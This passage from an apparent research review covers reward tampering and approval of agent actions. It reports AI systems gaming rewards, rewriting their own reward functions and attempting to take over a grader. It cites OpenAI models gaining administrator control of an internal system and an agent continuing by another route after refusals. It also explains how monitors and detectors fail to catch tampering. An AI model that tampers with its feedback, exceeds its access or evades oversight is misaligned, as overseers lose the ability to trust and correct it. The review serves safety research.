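The rules participants wrote blocked the least overreach, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of what the assistant proposed. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133. The difference from automated review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and some participants in the rule-writing group joined later and were not randomly assigned.

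Fewer prompts did not make people more selective, although a session of about 11 minutes may have been too short for much fatigue to develop. The automated reviewer flagged all seven overreaching actions, but participants still approved them 46% of the time. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, a step the task had not requested but many travellers would welcome. An approval score measures what the supervisor will accept when asked, which may differ from the task they set.

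### Showing consequences instead of commands

An approval prompt may also leave out information the reviewer needs. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

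Eighty volunteers, split across four versions of the approval prompt, each judged six safe and six unsafe proposals. Each later version of the prompt added to or reorganised the information in the one before.

| Prompt | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
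| Plus the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Organising those facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points was uncertain, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When violations depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with both versions. Reviewers took about twice as long per decision with the best prompt as with the short description, and they refused slightly more of the legitimate work.

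Automated reviewers also judge actions better when they can see the effects. The command `make clean`, which usually removes temporary files, can delete source code if the project defines it that way. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It receives a short report of the effects and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. On tasks where a tool's name hid a destructive effect, 7.8% ended in harm with this reviewer, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. The reviewer blocked only 1.0% of matched tasks in which the same command was harmless.

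This works well for deciding whether to keep an action, but using the same judgements in training needs more care. Farquhar and colleagues found that reward hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes. A report on the effects of one command gives the agent less room for reward hacking than a report on a finished task, but the agent could still learn to produce effects that merely look good in the report.

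### Fewer decisions, sorted by reversibility

The difference in rejection rates between plans and commands suggests asking people about fewer, larger decisions. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure does not show that they detect danger better. But they can compare a plan with their goal. Decisions can also be too large, as steps can in training. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review.

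A system can reserve approval prompts for actions that cannot be undone. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, either because the user had allowed actions without prompts or because the prompt did not make the effects clear. In their alternative, YoloFS, the agent works on a staged version of the files, and the user reviews all the changes at the end and chooses whether to keep them. YoloFS prompts the user in advance only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because that cannot be undone.

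On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it, with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, they noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes remained staged, so protection depended on the user noticing them in the final review.

Staging could also protect training scores kept in a file. An agent that overwrote the file would change only the staged version, so a learning algorithm that read the original would still receive the supervisor's score. The designer could use the final review to decide which changes to keep, but should still train on separate scores given before each action.

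Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action and how. Irreversible actions could then require extra confirmation, while routine reversible ones would not use up the reviewer's attention.

### Keeping the agent out of the reviewer's settings

A reviewer offers little protection if the agent can change the reviewer's rules. Anthropic's classifier therefore has a default rule against the agent modifying its own permission settings. Automated review also ignores users' broadest "allow" rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier.

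Settings stored inside a project need particular care, because in Anthropic's original design the agent could edit project files without review. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings files cannot switch a session to automated review or turn off permission checks. If they contain a setting to turn off the checks, the session starts in manual mode. YoloFS similarly prevents the agent from committing its own changes. In a training system, this protection should cover the statement of what the agent may do, any approval model and the stored scores.

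The system also needs to keep track of whether a refusal applied to a single action or a whole approach. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, an agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The developer could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had set. Salerno and colleagues recommend a separate way to give each kind of refusal. The same distinction matters in training, because a low score for one command does not necessarily discourage a different command with the same effect.

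## Testing whether a trained agent still tampers

A designer can test whether training has pushed an agent towards tampering by comparing the scores the supervisor gave with those that reached the learning algorithm. Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval this way in 2020, in the 3D simulator REALab. Researchers have since reported many cases of reward hacking by language models, but few involve tampering.

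### The test procedure

1. Build a task in which the agent could corrupt its feedback, and place the opportunity on or near the route that good work takes.
2. Record each score when the supervisor gives it, somewhere the agent cannot reach, and again when the learning algorithm reads it.
3. Choose a threshold, and count an episode as tampering if the two records ever differ by more than that.
4. Train a baseline agent on the same task with secure feedback, which arrives through a channel the agent cannot affect. Leave the corruptible channel in place and count how often this agent disturbs it.
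5. Stop training, run each agent for many episodes, and report both the share of episodes with tampering and the average true return.

The placement in step 1 matters because a myopic agent will not take extra steps to reach an opportunity to tamper. If the opportunity is far from its work, the agent can pass the test even if nothing protects against same-action corruption.

The baseline is necessary because agents also corrupt feedback by accident. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep its feedback mechanism working. Random exploratory actions or the environment can disturb the mechanism. They therefore recommend comparing the agent's corruption and task performance with those of a baseline agent. Performance matters because an agent could avoid tampering by doing nothing.

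Outside a simulator, the true score may be expensive to obtain. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a trading firm and alters the program that calculates the firm's profit. If the program values the firm's assets at $1 million but they can be sold for only $10, the calculation is corrupt. Regular sales would reveal this, but they cost money, so the firm may lose a great deal before anyone checks.

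With a human supervisor, comparing each recorded score with a protected copy reveals any change made after the supervisor gave it. If the agent has changed how the supervisor judges, the two records still match. To check for this, a second person who has had no contact with the agent could score a sample of the same actions. Since two people may disagree even without tampering, that person should also score a sample of the baseline agent's actions.

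### The door task in REALab

REALab stores each score as the distance between two movable blocks. The simulator records both the number it wrote and the number the learning algorithm later read from the blocks. If nothing disturbs the blocks, the two numbers agree except for small errors in the simulated physics. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the numbers differed by more than 10 at any point.

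In the main task, small apples worth 1 point each lie in a large room. Standing on a sensor unlocks the door to another room, which contains a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first.

The researchers first trained an agent with direct access to the true rewards. They used this agent as the secure-feedback baseline and calculated the approval scores for the other agents from its value estimates. An action's approval was its estimated value minus the average for all actions in that state. For example, if three actions had values of 12, 11 and 10, their approvals would be +1, 0 and −1. The researchers did not train the simulated approver to recognise or penalise tampering.

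| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without importance sampling | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

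The agent with ordinary training went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Its observed returns were roughly 300 times as large as in the secure version.

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval at a discount factor of 0. This changed both the kind of feedback and the horizon, so the table cannot show how much each contributed. The effect of decoupling is easier to isolate because the approval agents with and without it were otherwise the same. Decoupling lowered tampering from 18% to the baseline rate with policy gradients, and removed 14 of the 20 percentage points above the baseline with Q-learning.

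A designer who looked only at return might have thought the policy gradient agent without decoupling was safe. It tampered three times as often as the decoupled policy gradient agent but earned almost as much, because it disturbed the blocks when it came across them and then went back to the apples.

### Why the baseline is 6%

The secure-feedback agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, because it did not learn from them. But it had no reason to avoid them, and they were loose in the rooms where it worked, so in 6% of episodes it disturbed them enough to cross the threshold. A decoupled agent that crosses it at the same rate therefore shows no sign of a tampering incentive, although it still sometimes corrupts its feedback.

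An agent can tamper less than 6% of the time if it has a reason to avoid the blocks. When the researchers added a penalty for tampering to the secure-feedback agent's reward, its tampering rate fell to 2% and its return fell only slightly, to 14.4. Decoupled approval is designed to remove the reward for tampering, but it does not teach an agent to protect its feedback unless the supervisor also gives carelessness a low score.

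The baseline rate also depends on the threshold. The best agent averaged less than 15 points per episode, so the approvals of two actions in one step probably rarely differ by as much as 10. A corruption of 5 could then make a worse action look better without counting as tampering. A designer should set the threshold just above the errors that occur when nothing touches the mechanism, or report results for several thresholds. Counting the corrupted steps would also help, because an episode with one corrupted score counts the same as one in which every score is wrong.

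### What two training runs can show

Each result in the table is the average of two training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The researchers tested the finished agents over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between seeds, except in ordinary training, where they varied by 20 points across three runs. Returns varied by less than 1 point. The drop in tampering from 18% to 6% is much larger than the variation between runs, but the difference between returns of 13.4 and 13.7 is not.

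More test episodes would not make up for the small number of training runs. Suppose a method produces a tampering agent in one run out of five. With two runs, researchers would miss the problem 64% of the time (0.8²), however many episodes they tested. They would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Such failures are plausible, since decoupled policy gradients failed in five of 100 runs even in the two-action example.

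### A second task and random worlds

In a second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, the agent gathers good objects and avoids bad ones. This time the researchers trained the approver to penalise tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on rewards | 68% | 1.6 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 1% | 10.0 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without importance sampling | 1% | 11.6 |
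| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 3% | 13.4 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 1% | 14.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 1% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback | 1% | 14.1 |

All the approval agents stayed close to the baseline, with or without decoupling. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the approver, because agents trained with an approver that ignored tampering often tampered in this task too. Decoupling may therefore be unnecessary when the supervisor can recognise tampering and score it badly. The approver learned to do this from the simulator's records of true and observed rewards, which a human supervisor would not have.

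Tests in 1,000 small random worlds checked the mathematics more broadly, and decoupled policy gradients succeeded in all of them. On average, ordinary policy gradient training on approval received higher observed approval than the decoupled version but lower true approval. In other settings too, if a change to the training method raises observed scores but lowers true ones, the agent has probably found a way to corrupt its feedback.

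REALab also showed that the same accident affects methods differently. In the door task, agents that learned by copying a demonstrator did well with secure feedback, tampering in 8% of episodes and earning a return of 14.0. When they received the demonstrated actions as numbers stored in the blocks, their returns fell to roughly half or a quarter, depending on the method. A displaced block adds the same amount to every number, which does not affect comparisons between approval scores but turns one demonstrated action into another. The test therefore needs to use the same kind of feedback as the planned system.

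### Tampering detectors

Penalising detected tampering works only while the detector recognises the ways the agent tampers. Uesato and colleagues trained the ordinary agent against their detector, but the agent still tampered in 84% of episodes and earned 1.2, about the same as without a detector. The same kind of penalty had worked with secure feedback, where the agent had nothing to gain from evading the detector. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining detectors with training methods that do not reward undetected tampering.

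The agent took longer to start tampering when the detector was used in training, so an early test could have suggested that the penalty had worked. If the designer measures tampering with the same detector that supplies the penalty, even a late test could fail to find it. The final test should use the protected record of true scores, or a detector that played no part in training. Uesato and colleagues suggest using such a detector only to decide whether to deploy an agent. The detector would become less useful if the designer kept adjusting the training until an agent passed, because this would also select for agents whose tampering it misses.

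Experiments on language models show the same weakness. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalties prevented the reward hacks that a monitor detected, but the models still learned the ones it missed. The paper instead proposes using the monitor to control how the model learns from flagged behaviour, without changing the reward, so that evading the monitor does not earn a higher reward.

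*Steering RL Training* reports less reward hacking when training used a monitor with access to the correct answer about whether the model had hacked. The resulting models performed at least as well as one trained where hacking was impossible. Less accurate monitors also reduced hacking. The result for the perfect monitor is mainly a best case, because a designer who always knew when an agent had tampered would hardly need another protection.

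If no record of true feedback exists, a designer can look for statistical traces of tampering. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies models that respond to certain prompts in two distinct ways, one of them biased, while the reward model scores the biased responses higher. Its test checks whether the responses to a prompt form separate clusters with different rewards. The test flagged 50 prompts for the tampering model and two for an ordinary one, and the most common word pair in the flagged prompts was the phrase that triggered the behaviour. Its false positive rate was 56%, so it can help a designer choose which prompts to inspect but cannot establish that a model tampers.

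### Language models that control their own scores

Most reports of cheating by language models do not separate tampering from other reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides reward hacking by what the model exploits: superficial features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, weaknesses of the evaluator, or the environment where scoring takes place. It puts reward tampering in the last group, along with rewriting tests and finding misleading camera angles. That group is still broader than tampering, because a misleading camera angle leaves the scoring channel intact.

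Anthropic's 2024 study *Sycophancy to subterfuge* reports the best-known early case of actual tampering. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the researchers trained models on a series of environments that became progressively easier to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without ever having been trained to do so. Training the models to be harmless did not eliminate the behaviour, nor did training them not to game the earlier environments.

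Such a test may need to be large. At the study's rate of 45 in 32,768, a designer who ran 500 trials would see no tampering about half the time, and would need about 2,200 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested a more direct form of control. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade became the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In a third, the model did the task without grading itself.

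When Llama's own grade determined its reward on a summarisation task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards, accuracy was about 0.20. Self-grading is the simplest form of same-action corruption, because the model writes the score for the answer it has just given. Africa and Ting also prove that if a false grade always earns 1 and honest work earns at most r, the false grade is better by at least 1 − r whatever the discount factor, so myopic optimisation would not help.

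As in REALab, the baseline was above zero. On summarisation, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55 when the grades did not set the reward, and by about 0.92 when they did. Only the difference, about 0.37, is evidence of an incentive, and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades while getting 75% of the answers right, so here too good performance did not rule out tampering.

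Africa and Ting replaced the corruptible score with a secure external reward, which they describe as "decoupling" the grade from the reward. This is not decoupled approval, which is meant for cases where no secure score is available.

### The gridworld tests of 2026

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* converts the AI Safety Gridworlds into text. Each environment has an observed reward and a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted, much like the two records in REALab. Only one environment, Tomato Watering, tests for tampering. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket to make every tomato appear watered.

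| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Three of the four models earned a higher observed reward than hidden reward, which means they had corrupted their observations. None of them came close to exploiting the bucket fully, which would have earned an observed reward of about 55. The prompts did not explain the task or the reward, and the study had no baseline agent, so some of the corruption may have been accidental.

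These models also had no reinforcement learning in the environment, so the results do not show whether training there creates an incentive to tamper. The study did train four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but on environments that test for other problems. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps but can earn reward by moving back and forth over one arrow. Before training, the models scored poorly on both observed and hidden reward. After training, the two largest had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. This is strong evidence that training can teach a model to exploit a flawed reward, but the exploit was not tampering because the scoring worked as written.

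A designer should read what an agent did as well as its score. In one test of whether agents resist interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden reward, but its reasoning showed that it had walked into the interruption tile because it mistook it for an object to collect. Similarly, an agent might leave its feedback mechanism alone only because it has not realised what the mechanism does.

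### What the laboratories have found

The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, rates the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely models are to hack. It rests on two studies, of which only Anthropic's 2024 study concerned tampering; the other examined how reasoning models game a badly specified task. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it omits the following year's findings.

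*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveys many cases of reward hacking. The evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack about 80% of its attempts at an early set of coding tasks, including by trying to steal the grading criteria. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to obtain answers to a test. Both cases are serious, but tampering means changing the scoring itself, for example by rewriting the tests, and stealing an answer key doesn't do that. Rogero reports that current agents also exploit the tests themselves.

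The OpenAI case is also relevant to protecting a record of true feedback. During training, the models exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months and eventually gained administrator control of it. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed. A designer testing models this capable cannot assume that a file on the same network is out of the models' reach.

Anthropic has produced the clearest recent evidence that ordinary reward hacking can lead to tampering. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments known to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model was willing to tamper with its reward function, and in one case it tried to take over the grader. The researchers think this plausibly approximates what would happen if a developer made little effort to prevent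 reward hacking. The experiment does not show how often models from Anthropic's normal training would tamper.

The model behaved well when the test had no obvious grader or when misbehaving would not raise its score. Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem. A tampering test therefore needs a visible grader that the model could corrupt and a reward for corrupting it.

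### Measuring the motive before the behaviour

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model behaves well only because it expects the test to reward good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to detect this by training two copies of a model on invented documents that describe opposite preferences. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and the developer prefers the alternative. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies use the style shows how far the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points.

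The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on, while preferences between other authorities changed little. In later versions, the model's honesty also depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. As a check, they tested a different model before and after other researchers trained it to hack rewards. Its gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

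The method measures reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model may never tamper, and an agent with no concept of a grader can learn to tamper by trial and error, as the REALab agents presumably did. But a large gap is a reason to distrust a test that finds no tampering. The designer could repeat the test on copies of the model that hold opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards tampering.

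### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to directly compare human-in-the-loop approval with decoupled approval. Uesato and colleagues tested only decoupled approval, and the evidence on the burden each arrangement places on people comes from separate studies.

Decoupled approval also appears to be untested on language models. Farquhar and colleagues cite it in their work on MONA, but in their main language-model experiments they scored the steps the agent took. There is no obvious technical obstacle to testing it, since a language model can propose two actions from the same state, run one and send the other to the supervisor. Common training methods already sample several responses to each prompt.

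A direct comparison could use coding agents that can edit the file storing their scores. One group would wait for a score before each action, a second would use decoupled approval, a third would learn from approval of actions already taken, and a fourth would have secure feedback. All four would have the same supervisor and a discount factor of 0, so that only the feedback arrangement differed.

The experiment should also vary how the edit corrupts the scores. In theory, both approval arrangements would work if the edit temporarily raised every score by the same amount. The choice between them should matter more if the edit raised only the scores for similar edits. Making that increase permanent would show how much protection the power to refuse actions adds.

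The comparison would also need human supervisors. REALab's simulated approver never tired and could evaluate actions the agent had not taken as easily as those it had. People may tire, and they may find actions the agent has not taken harder to judge. The experiment should therefore record how much time people spend and how accurate their scores are, as well as tampering and true return.
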